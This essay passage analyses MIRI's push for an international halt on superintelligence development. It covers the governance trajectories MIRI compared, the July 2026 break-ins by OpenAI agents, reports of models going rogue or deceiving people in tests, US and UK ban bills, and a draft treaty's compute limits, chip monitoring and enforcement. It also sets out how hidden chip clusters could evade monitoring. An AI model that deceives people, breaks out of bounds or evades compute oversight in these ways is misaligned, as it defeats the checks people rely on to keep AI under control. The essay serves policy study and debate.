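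In May 2025, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Technical Governance Team compared this route with three others in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. (Peter Barnett is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) They considered how well each route would guard against loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and a lasting authoritarian lock-in. They called the four routes trajectories:

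- **Off switch and halt.** Countries jointly build the means to stop frontier development and then probably use them, either after a frightening incident or before one. A short pause would give them time to arrange a long moratorium.
- **US national project.** The United States races to build superintelligence first, perhaps in a centralised effort like the Manhattan Project, and tries to keep chips and research secrets from crossing its borders.
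- **Light-touch.** Governments leave most decisions to the companies. MIRI's summary describes this as similar to the state of affairs in April 2026.
- **Threat of sabotage.** States hold back one another's projects by threatening cyberattacks or the destruction of data centres, or by carrying them out.

MIRI rejects the national project because it combines a race with methods nobody can rely on. Rivals would have strong reasons to attack or sabotage it, and even if the United States won, its AI systems might end up with the power. The light-touch route may carry slightly less risk of war, but it does nothing about loss of control, and openly releasing very capable models would help people who want to make biological weapons. Sabotage could keep capabilities low for a while, but each state would have to spot a rival's project early enough to stop it, and one misjudged attack could start a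 war. Countries that had stopped racing for military advantage might still build dangerous systems for profit.

These objections are reasonable, but the comparison is somewhat lopsided. MIRI largely evaluates a halt that is lasting, global and enforceable, but judges the other routes more by how they would probably turn out. A halt that one large country evaded, or that others enforced by airstrike, could also lead to war. Strong monitoring could also help an authoritarian government, though MIRI thinks this risk is fairly low if countries build the monitoring system together before any one of them has a decisive lead. The main rival to a halt has since become slower development under an international agreement, which none of the four trajectories quite matches.

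### Money, staff and dissent

MIRI changed what it spent money on much more than how much it spent. In its end-of-2024 update, MIRI reported yearly expenses of $5.4 million to $7.7 million for 2019 to 2023, with the peak in 2020 and the low in 2022. It had begun to scale back alignment research in late 2020, well before it turned to politics. By the end of 2024, it was hiring for new communications and technical governance teams, and its $16 million in reserves would last just over two years. It did not know whether the donors who had funded its alignment research would also fund advocacy.

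MIRI's spending rose to about $7.1 million in 2025. That December it ran its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. Its central budget projection for 2026 was $8 million. It still supports a small amount of alignment research. As an American charity, it can do only limited lobbying, so it works with organisations that are freer to campaign for particular laws.

The strategy update includes Lisa Thiergart's dissent from the move. Thiergart, who founded the Technical Governance Team the following month, accepted a short-term push on policy but thought MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term lay in research. She wanted more empirical staff and more work on technical questions that regulators would have to answer, such as which measurements a safety standard should use. She thought government scientists and AI companies needed strong technical evidence more than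 the public needed philosophical arguments. She also expected more from influencing the companies' decision-makers and building a scientific consensus than from substantial regulation within one to three years.

Those three years are nearly over, and neither the United States nor Britain has passed anything close to a halt. Thiergart was right to expect little from regulation so soon. It is less clear that her alternative would have achieved more, since the companies have kept building stronger models while warning about them. MIRI also followed part of her advice by setting up a team that does technical work for policymakers.

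Some people outside MIRI feared that its political efforts would fail and that it would discourage others from doing technical research. One commenter on MIRI's update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter thought that a field can look hopeless simply because everyone in it has the wrong concepts. Physicists, for example, spent decades searching for the ether before Einstein did without it, and the breakthrough came suddenly. On this view, alignment needs more people with unusual ideas, and a famous institute may discourage them by announcing that there isn't time.

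The worry about MIRI's tone is fair, though it's hard to know how many people the message has put off. MIRI's withdrawal did the field little harm, because its main project had already failed. The ether example shows only that a sudden breakthrough is possible. Someone who thinks AGI may be nine years away needs a reason to expect a breakthrough by then.

### The warning of July 2026

In the off-switch trajectory, a serious incident might persuade the United States or the wider world that catastrophe was close, and lead to broad agreement on a pause. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 have come closest so far to such a warning. Yudkowsky and colleagues complain that OpenAI admitted only part of the truth at the end of July, and that outsiders learned in August that the situation was much worse than its first announcements had implied.

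The political reaction was quick. On 10 August Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, called for a pause in a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He reminded them that their companies had said they would stop or pause if their systems became too risky to control. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) traces the alarm to all three companies' reports of models going rogue, and to researchers' use of AI to develop new viruses. OpenAI had slowed the release of its model Astra the week before the letter, and released it on 3 September, the day Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

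The incident therefore helped to delay one product briefly and to prompt a good deal of political activity, but it led to no broad agreement on a pause. MIRI could fairly answer that nobody had built an off switch that could have been used. Even so, the episode counts against any plan that relies on a warning. When people recover from an incident, as they did from this one, governments can treat it as a security problem to patch. MIRI itself says that humanity may want to act before any warning shot, because there is no guarantee of getting one in time.

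### Two bills to ban superintelligence

On 23 September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

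The first definition is far easier to meet than MIRI's, since a system would only have to match people across many tasks. A court might find that some existing models already do. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, including the ability to deceive humans. Models have already deceived people in tests, so this part could apply immediately.

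In other ways the bill is weaker than a halt. It would ban superintelligence permanently, but it would pause other advanced AI only until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, whether or not anyone had learned by then how to align a more powerful system. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Scher and colleagues reject this kind of licensing. The pause would also bind only the United States at first, although the bill would make it American policy to seek a ban everywhere. Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. MIRI shares this concern about the United States stopping alone.

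Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, nevertheless judged it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach. A bipartisan alternative, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, but Common Dreams notes that companies could ignore them.

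The British bill is closer to what MIRI wants. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, police, intelligence services or government. Anyone who tried to build one could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

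The draft would also make it a crime to work on automating AI research, the step Scher and colleagues most want to prevent. It would create part of an off switch by requiring designated suppliers of computing power to record who used it, how much they used and, as far as the suppliers knew, what for. Ministers would have to work toward an international agreement.

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter in support. They also asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue a treaty (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government declined to back the bill but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November. Without the government's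 help, the bill is unlikely to pass, since private members' bills very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

### Support for limits, and support for a halt

On 30 November Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. MIRI would recognise this danger, but Burnham did not propose to stop it. He wants international agreement that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers should report risks and incidents, that independent experts should check their work, and that AI should serve the public good (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on these lines at the G20. A company could meet all of these demands, at least on paper,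 while training a larger model each year.

President Trump is further from MIRI's position. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He has since softened a little. After talks with President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account of the talks, China said that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The same month *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay weakens the common objection that Beijing would never take the subject seriously, though it is not a negotiating position.

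American politics has also shifted since Cappelletti said the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the newsletter *Transformer* judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Candidates talked mostly about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so the result is not a mandate to stop superintelligence. AP-NORC found in October that most American adults think AI is developing too fast, but people who think so may still prefer safety rules to a worldwide halt.

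MIRI deserves some credit for the change in mood, but probably not much for any particular event. It brought the extinction argument to a large audience in 2023 and again with the 2025 book, which Representative Brad Sherman held up in Congress in January 2026. But another organisation drafted the British bill, Sanders pointed to rogue models and AI-designed viruses, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were also asking for more oversight. The public conversation of 2023 also owed a great deal to ChatGPT, Hinton and Bengio. MIRI may have made it easier for politicians to understand the incidents when they came, roughly as Bourgon hoped, but that influence is hard to separate from everything else that was happening.

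MIRI's decision to turn to governments looks better than it did in January 2024. A ban on superintelligence now has named sponsors in two legislatures, and the American and Chinese leaders are at least discussing guardrails. Governments are clearly more likely to adopt some limits than they were then, and probably more likely to adopt a halt. But the chance of a halt started very low, and the leaders who would have to agree to one have so far asked for much less.

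## What the draft agreement forbids and how compliance would be checked

The Agreement sets out the terms governments would sign if they decided on a halt. It has fifteen articles, and Scher and colleagues describe most of its numbers as guesses that negotiators should revise. It defines ASI as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The Agreement limits things that people can measure, mainly computation and chips, so inspectors would never have to decide whether a particular system meets that definition. Anyone who exceeds the limits without permission counts as trying to build ASI.

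### A council of two

The United States and China would found the coalition and form its Executive Council, which could act only when all its members agreed. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would track chips, monitor training and update thresholds day to day. In an emergency, its director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries could join the coalition, and the council could later give some of them a seat.

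Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and its disputed status would complicate any treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it accepts nuclear inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It relied much more on a central authority, a new International Superintelligence Agency that would have done most of the checking itself. The agency's council would have had five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, and would have decided most questions by majority. If the agency did not respond to a proposed medium-sized training run within 30 days, the developer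 could have gone ahead.

Under the newer draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve such a run in writing. The two countries also do much of the verification with their own intelligence services, and the CTB shares everything it learns with them. The change probably makes the Agreement easier for both countries to accept, since neither has to put much trust in an outside body. It also lets each country veto investigations of itself.

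### Limits on training

The Agreement sets three thresholds for computation. The last column of the table shows how long 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster allowed outside a monitored facility, would take to reach each one.

| Computation in one run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No notice or approval | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval, monitoring, listed methods only | One week to two years |
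| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |
| Post-training of more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than ten weeks |

For a training run in the monitored band, the developer gives the CTB the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors check that every method is on an approved list. During the run, the CTB can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

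The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. A training run of that size would cost about a million dollars, and the largest runs of 2025 used roughly 500 times as much computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI would rather limit abilities directly, but developers only discover what a model can do after they have trained it, when it may be too late. The draft limits computation instead because developers can calculate it in advance.

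Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train an ASI. Researchers can predict quite well how a model's error at guessing text falls as computation rises, but they cannot tell from the error which practical abilities the model will have. The predictions also assume fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving quickly. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* therefore calls the limit "a gamble" that 10²⁴ FLOP will not be enough to train an ASI with the methods available when the halt begins. It compares the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead and ought to brake.

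Some of the safety margin would disappear before the halt started. When MIRI published the Agreement in November 2025, it imagined the halt taking effect in one to two years. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a 10²⁴ FLOP run would by then produce a model that would have needed 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 2025 methods, at least as much as DeepSeek-V3 used.

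People could keep using any model that existed before the Agreement, however much computation went into it. They could train small models without permission, and build specialised systems for uses such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics. The CTB could exempt some projects, such as those in medicine or self-driving cars, even from the upper limit. Companies could keep their chips and continue selling access to their current models.

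Those models would become outdated, however. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight for each fragment of text, so 10²³ FLOP would let a developer train an existing model with a trillion active weights on about 17 billion more fragments. That is roughly a thousandth of the text in a large original training run. It might be enough to add recent knowledge or a new specialism, but not to rebuild the model.

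### Sixteen chips

Limits on training would be hard to enforce without knowing where the chips are, so the Agreement covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have to keep these clusters in declared facilities that are open to inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

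An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, twice its rate with the more precise 16-bit ones. If the owner of 16 chips keeps them at half their maximum speed, a run at the upper limit takes

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 6.25 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about two years. MIRI thinks so long a run would be unprecedented and might well come to light.

By the same calculation, sixteen chips would reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in only ten weeks, and the developer could start from a powerful model that anyone can download. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and companies had openly released many of them. An owner who hid ten clusters of 16 chips, and could link them without losing speed, would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about ten weeks. The Agreement forbids both workarounds, but small clusters are hard to find, and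 MIRI concedes that the 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

Governments would look for the biggest sites first. Scher and colleagues expect them to be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, and those above 100 by the hundredth. They expect the rest to take up to two years, although the Agreement allows only 120 days for all clusters. Satellites can detect the largest data centres by their power lines and waste heat. For smaller ones, investigators would rely more on sales records, interviews with technicians and sting operations against smugglers.

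MIRI considers it uncertain whether inspectors would find a site with 1,000 chips, and quite difficult to find one with fewer than 100. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, but would need about 16 years for 5 × 10²⁶, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2025. Because the threshold is low, inspectors could miss a few medium-sized sites without letting anyone match the frontier quickly, as long as algorithms did not improve much.

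New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors would monitor each chip from the factory to a declared site. Members could normally trade chips with each other, but would need the council's unanimous approval to trade the machines that make them, since a country might join, build up its own factories and then leave. MIRI acknowledges that China has a growing supply chain of its own, which makes this bottleneck less reliable.

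### Telling training from ordinary use

Inspectors would have to confirm that nobody was training a forbidden model in the declared facilities. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun part of a declared job to see whether the result matched. They could also slow the connections between chips. With 2025 algorithms, large training runs require chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slower connections would make large-scale training impractical while still allowing finished models to run.

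Chips could eventually report their own use, but Scher and colleagues expect the necessary security features to take two to five years to develop. Until then, they want inspectors on site and any chips switched off if their use cannot be verified. Researchers were still working on the technical problems in 2026. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes equipment that engineers could add quickly to existing data centres. MIRI also published work on limiting the connections between chips and on whether covert training spread across many sites could undermine a halt.

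Verification would be less strict at the most sensitive sites, where an intelligence agency or army could ask for automatic monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Neither founding state seems likely to sign without this concession, but a government would also be most likely to hide a forbidden project in a military data centre.

### Why limit research as well

A limit on chips alone would become weaker as training methods improved, and a threefold annual improvement would weaken it quickly. To give the same assurance after *t* years, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to

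16 ÷ 3*ᵗ*.

The limit would be 5.3 H100 chips after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs. By the fourth year, when the limit would be 0.2, inspectors would have to start monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this, and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress could also be much faster. A December 2025 MIRI analysis suggested that the computation needed to match earlier models' abilities might fall 60-fold a year. At that rate, an ability that requires 16 chips would require only one about eight months later. This "catch-up" rate is less relevant to how soon somebody could reach an entirely new ability, which is the main danger. But even the threefold rate would defeat a halt meant to last decades.

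Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average hides. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might get no warning of a similar discovery during a halt. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computation that tracking chips would hardly help.

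The argument for restricting research seems sound, but governments may not be able to enforce the restriction, because research leaves much less physical evidence than a data centre does.

### How to check on a researcher

The Agreement restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training across many sites or otherwise evade the limits
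- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips, which would make a hidden data centre easier to power and conceal

A division of the CTB would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and provide a secure place to report accidental discoveries.

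Verification would focus on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted work, track their employment, and place auditors in organisations whose work was close to what the agreement restricts. Members would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. A contract that forbade an employee to report a violation would have no force.

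The approved list of methods, which the book's draft did not include, would provide another check, because a new technique in a monitored run would suggest that somebody had done banned research. This would work well against a company that wanted to profit openly from a discovery, but it would miss a group that used its discovery only on hidden chips.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from the Agreement and examines what makes such a ban easier or harder to verify. Verification is easier because researchers need computation to test ideas and few people can advance the frontier. The likely automation of AI research would make it harder. The paper does not specify where the boundary of forbidden research should lie, and the Agreement leaves most of the details to the CTB. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers might pursue an alternative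 approach to AI undetected, and that verification would need continual revision.

The restriction on research is the least finished part of the design. Companies would know fairly clearly what a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP allows, but a ban on research that would "significantly" raise general abilities leaves much more to officials' judgment. The same mathematical idea could improve both a medical model and a general one. A vague boundary might also deter people from useful work, including work on alignment.

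Governments and scientists have restricted research before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it. In 1975, biologists agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. This last precedent may be the most useful for AI, because a halt would leave thousands of highly paid specialists looking for other work. Scher and colleagues note that the precedents show such measures can be adopted, but don't show that they would succeed for AI.

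### From questions to airstrikes

A country that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, and the accused would have five days to give one. The council could then order a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, and the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the country to give up chips or call for sanctions.

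As a last resort, the Agreement would let any member take "protective action" against a project anywhere in the world, such as sabotaging it by cyberattack, seizing its chips or bombing its data centre. The attacker would need credible evidence of an attempt to build ASI, and would have to say publicly what it was targeting and under what conditions it would stop. It could not keep territory or try to change the country's government. Countries that had never joined or had left could also be targeted.

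The Agreement is explicit about force because Scher and colleagues think deterrence works better when everyone understands the consequences. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They also mention North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

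None of those cases shows how to enforce a rule against the United States or China. The council must be unanimous to order a challenge inspection, so either country could block a visit to its own territory. Inspectors would already be inside declared sites, but if one country suspected the other of hiding a site, it would have only its own intelligence and whatever pressure it could apply. It could legally strike on its own authority, and the council would review the strike afterwards. The Agreement asks members not to treat a justified strike as a provocation, but a nuclear power can't be relied on to comply.

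For the two most important members, the final stage of enforcement looks a lot like the threat of mutual sabotage that MIRI considers too dangerous as a main strategy. The Agreement's one improvement is that each side would know far more about what the other was doing, so there should be fewer false alarms. Most of the protection against cheating by a superpower would have to come from this information and from leaders' own fear of ASI.

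### Four objections

Some people worry that the Agreement would help authoritarian governments, because it requires states to centralise AI hardware and track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built an aligned ASI, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They also think that narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries could limit abuse.

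The comparison is less persuasive coming from MIRI than from someone more optimistic about alignment. If MIRI is right that nobody could control an ASI built with present methods, the company's leaders would die rather than become dictators. The risk of abuse under a halt also varies by country. A promise to protect whistleblowers gives little protection where the courts do not restrain the government, although asylum abroad might help those who could leave.

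A second objection is that a halt would sacrifice enormous benefits. Scher and colleagues accept some loss but try to limit it. A stricter treaty could require countries to destroy their chips and close the factories, so that a country that broke the rules might need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer to leave existing chips running, which preserves current services, and rely on inspection. People would still lose whatever better general models might have done for science and medicine, and for anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is very small, that loss could outweigh the gain in safety.

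Governments would have reason to find existing chips even if new production will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's total. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Anyone who gathered even 100,000 of them in one place could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two weeks. This argument is convincing, at least for large stocks of chips.

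MIRI has less of an answer to new methods that need little computation, and concedes that the Agreement would not hold up if a very different kind of AI succeeded on ordinary hardware. The ban on research makes such a discovery less likely, and the CTB could extend it to other approaches, but if the ban failed, inspectors could not detect the work by counting chips. Letting research continue freely would hardly reduce this danger, so the objection mainly limits how much confidence anyone should have in a long halt.

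### A path in stages

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. They sketch a six-stage path, as an illustration rather than a recommendation. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would jointly promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries would also begin to track chips at home and fund research on verification. In the second stage, they would open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most powerful systems and warn each other before large training runs.

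In the third stage, countries would negotiate binding limits and test the inspection methods. The full Agreement would take effect in the fourth. In the fifth, the world would work on alignment and other problems, such as unemployment and concentrated power, and in the sixth it would build superintelligence safely.

The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never happened, since secure lines and chip records would help in any crisis. For the same reason, taking them would be little evidence that governments would go further. Countries could warn each other about training runs for years while the runs kept growing. The "joint guardrails" that Trump and Xi discussed in November 2026 would belong in the first stage or perhaps the second, depending on what they contain. The hardest political step comes between the second stage and the fourth, when the two countries would have to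 stop doing something they both consider valuable.

### Whether AI has overtaken the design

The Agreement assumes that the halt will come before AI can do a substantial part of AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models would not obviously bring ASI much closer, so they concentrated on training and left ordinary use mostly alone. They warned that governments would also have to control the use of any model that could automate AI development or cause a catastrophe simply by running.

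By November 2025, MIRI was citing anecdotal evidence that AI was significantly speeding up development inside AI companies. It thought AI might plausibly do frontier research on its own within a couple of years, and noted OpenAI's plan to develop a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research.

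OpenAI's target date is still more than a year away, but the automation that the Agreement was meant to prevent has clearly begun. The assumption that existing models are safe to leave unsupervised is also much weaker than it was in 2025.

The limits on training would still be useful because they would keep companies from building a more capable generation of models. Inspectors would have a harder job, though, because slow cables between chips hinder training but still let a model run, so they would not stop it from doing forbidden research. An inspector would have to distinguish an AI improving a training algorithm from one fixing a company's accounting software, when both would mostly be writing and testing code. That would require someone to look at what customers were asking the models to do. AI companies already monitor use for signs of biological weapons work, but Scher and colleagues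 do not know how reliable that monitoring is, and they warn that the task might become impossible as models improve.

Interviews would also reveal less. A few hundred people are few enough to watch, but that helps less if each of them can direct thousands of AI agents. Governments also cannot recall models that companies have already released for anyone to download, and people could run many of these models on 16 or fewer unmonitored chips.

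Limits on training computation also miss some of the capability a model gains from more computation after training. Since OpenAI's o-series, developers have made models more capable by letting them work longer on each answer. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, examines what this trend means for the Agreement's three limits. If working longer can make up for less training, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP gives less protection than it seems to, and governments would have to restrict large-scale use as well or lower the limit further.

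As a fallback, the Agreement requires owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Applying that rule to AI research could shut down many of the services the Agreement is meant to preserve and so remove one of the main incentives to join. A milder version would let people use weaker models freely but keep the strongest in monitored facilities, with strict limits on research. Most everyday uses would survive, but companies could no longer use their best models without restriction for their own programming. Officials would also have to decide which models were too strong, using tests that MIRI considers an uncertain guide to what a model can do.

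## What the years of a halt are meant to be used for

If most alignment researchers are working on the wrong problems, as MIRI believes, twenty more years of their work may not help. MIRI still favors a long halt because it would keep people alive in the meantime, whatever the researchers did, and would give them time for slower science and for political decisions that a race leaves no room for.

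### What MIRI wants the time for

In its May 2026 summary of the Agreement, MIRI says the halt would give the world "breathing room" to coordinate better, make critical infrastructure more resilient and research how to design superhuman minds safely. Scher and colleagues would also use the time to address unemployment, misuse of AI and concentrated power, and they expect the list of problems to change as people learn more. They think world leaders would probably want years to work on these problems even if somebody solved alignment quickly. A government could therefore want a long halt without believing alignment is hard.

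Time would help more with some of these problems than with others. Scher and colleagues think that defenders may eventually be able to secure all critical computer systems, but that attackers may get capable AI before they finish. A halt would mostly stop the attackers' models from improving while the defenders kept patching. Defence against biological weapons may never become practical, so governments would have to use the time to set up lasting controls on who can use dangerous models.

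Automation would continue to change the job market during a halt, because companies would still be finding uses for existing models. In an interview with Tom Reed, an alignment researcher describes a large "product overhang", meaning that society could spend years learning to use the systems it already has. The researcher gives this as a reason not to fear for economic growth. Governments could plan for automation more easily if the models' abilities stayed roughly fixed.

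In a 2026 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explains how the problems depend on one another. Developers would need to be able to give a system the goals they intended and check that they had succeeded. Someone would also have to choose those goals. Even then, another group could build a badly aligned ASI unless the owners of the well-aligned one used it to stop them, which would give those owners enormous power.

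Bourgon favours giving a superintelligence a goal like Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition". The system would try to work out what people would want if they had more time to think and were more like the people they hope to be, and then help them achieve it. Bourgon has not heard of any other plan that would make a world with superintelligence go well. It is far from obvious that billions of people who disagree would converge on anything, however long they thought. But philosophers and politicians could work on that question during a halt without any new models.

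### Delay as an end and as a means

A halt might be worthwhile because people would stay alive during it, or because it would lead to a solution. MIRI relies on both reasons, and they need different evidence.

Delay alone is enough for some of the aims MIRI gives for a halt. MIRI calls a moratorium the minimum needed to keep the world from destroying itself, and the Agreement's stated purpose is to reduce the risk of extinction. A working halt would serve both aims from its first day by preventing ASI from being built. But Scher and colleagues treat delay as a means to solving alignment when they propose to hold off ASI "for as long as is necessary to solve critical alignment challenges". *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* takes the same view. Its basic argument is that, in some realistic scenarios, humanity will die or lose power unless restraint gives alignment research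 more time.

A simple calculation shows how much the difference matters. Suppose that a halt lasts *H* years and nobody learns anything from it, so that an ASI is as likely to kill everyone afterwards as before. Call that probability *p*. Count an ordinary year of human life as 1, and a year with a safe ASI as 1 + *v*, where *v* stands for the extra benefits. Compared with building ASI immediately, the halt gains on average

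*H*[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 + *v*)] = *H*[*p* − (1 − *p*)*v*],

which is positive only if *v* is less than *p*/(1 − *p*).

On the podcast, Bourgon put the chance of disaster at perhaps 75% on some days and 25% on more hopeful ones. At 75%, pure delay is worthwhile as long as a safe ASI would add less than three times the value of an ordinary year. At 25%, the limit falls to a third of an ordinary year's value, and at 10% to a ninth. Someone who expects a safe ASI to cure most diseases could easily put its added value above a ninth.

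MIRI's claim that even a 10% risk justifies a halt depends heavily on the halt leading to a solution. If research during the halt cut the risk from 10% to 1%, it would save humanity's whole future in nine cases out of a hundred, and a wait of a few decades would be small by comparison. For MIRI's research leaders, who put the risk above 90%, delay alone would justify a halt unless a safe ASI would add more than nine times the value of an ordinary year.

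MIRI does not think a halt could last indefinitely. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to create AI eventually, or some rogue actor would get around the ban. *Resources for Chapter 13*, from the same collection, calls the time gained from a halt "ultimately finite". Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that such an agreement would not last 50 years. He called it a stopgap for perhaps 10 or 20 years and added that "we have to do something with the time".

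If no solution ever came, then, a halt would give everyone another decade or two of ordinary life, followed by much the same gamble. Those years would mean a great deal to anyone who would otherwise have died, but MIRI wants much more. Bourgon thinks building a superintelligence that people could steer would be the best thing humanity could do for its future, and does not want to give that up permanently.

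### Five years or several decades

Scher and colleagues plan for a halt lasting decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They concede that a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the risk compared with the present race, but say it might not be enough. In the online discussion of the Agreement, one commenter complained that the paper blurs the claim that the world needs to halt for decades with the claim that it might need to, and accepted only the weaker claim. The text supports that weaker claim too, since Scher and colleagues allow that leaders might later settle for a shorter halt and ask them to weigh the risks and benefits of different lengths.

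Planning for a long halt is sensible because leaders could probably end a long halt early more easily than they could extend a short one. A five-year pause would expire just when companies were most eager to resume, and Washington and Beijing would have to negotiate again. One drawback of a long halt is that a student who hears that nobody will train a stronger model for thirty years may decide to study something other than alignment.

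Bourgon's estimate of 10 or 20 years is also hard to reconcile with MIRI's view that finding alignment solutions could easily take several generations. If both estimates are right, a halt would end long before ordinary research had finished. Either the agreement has to last longer than Bourgon expects, or something has to speed up the research.

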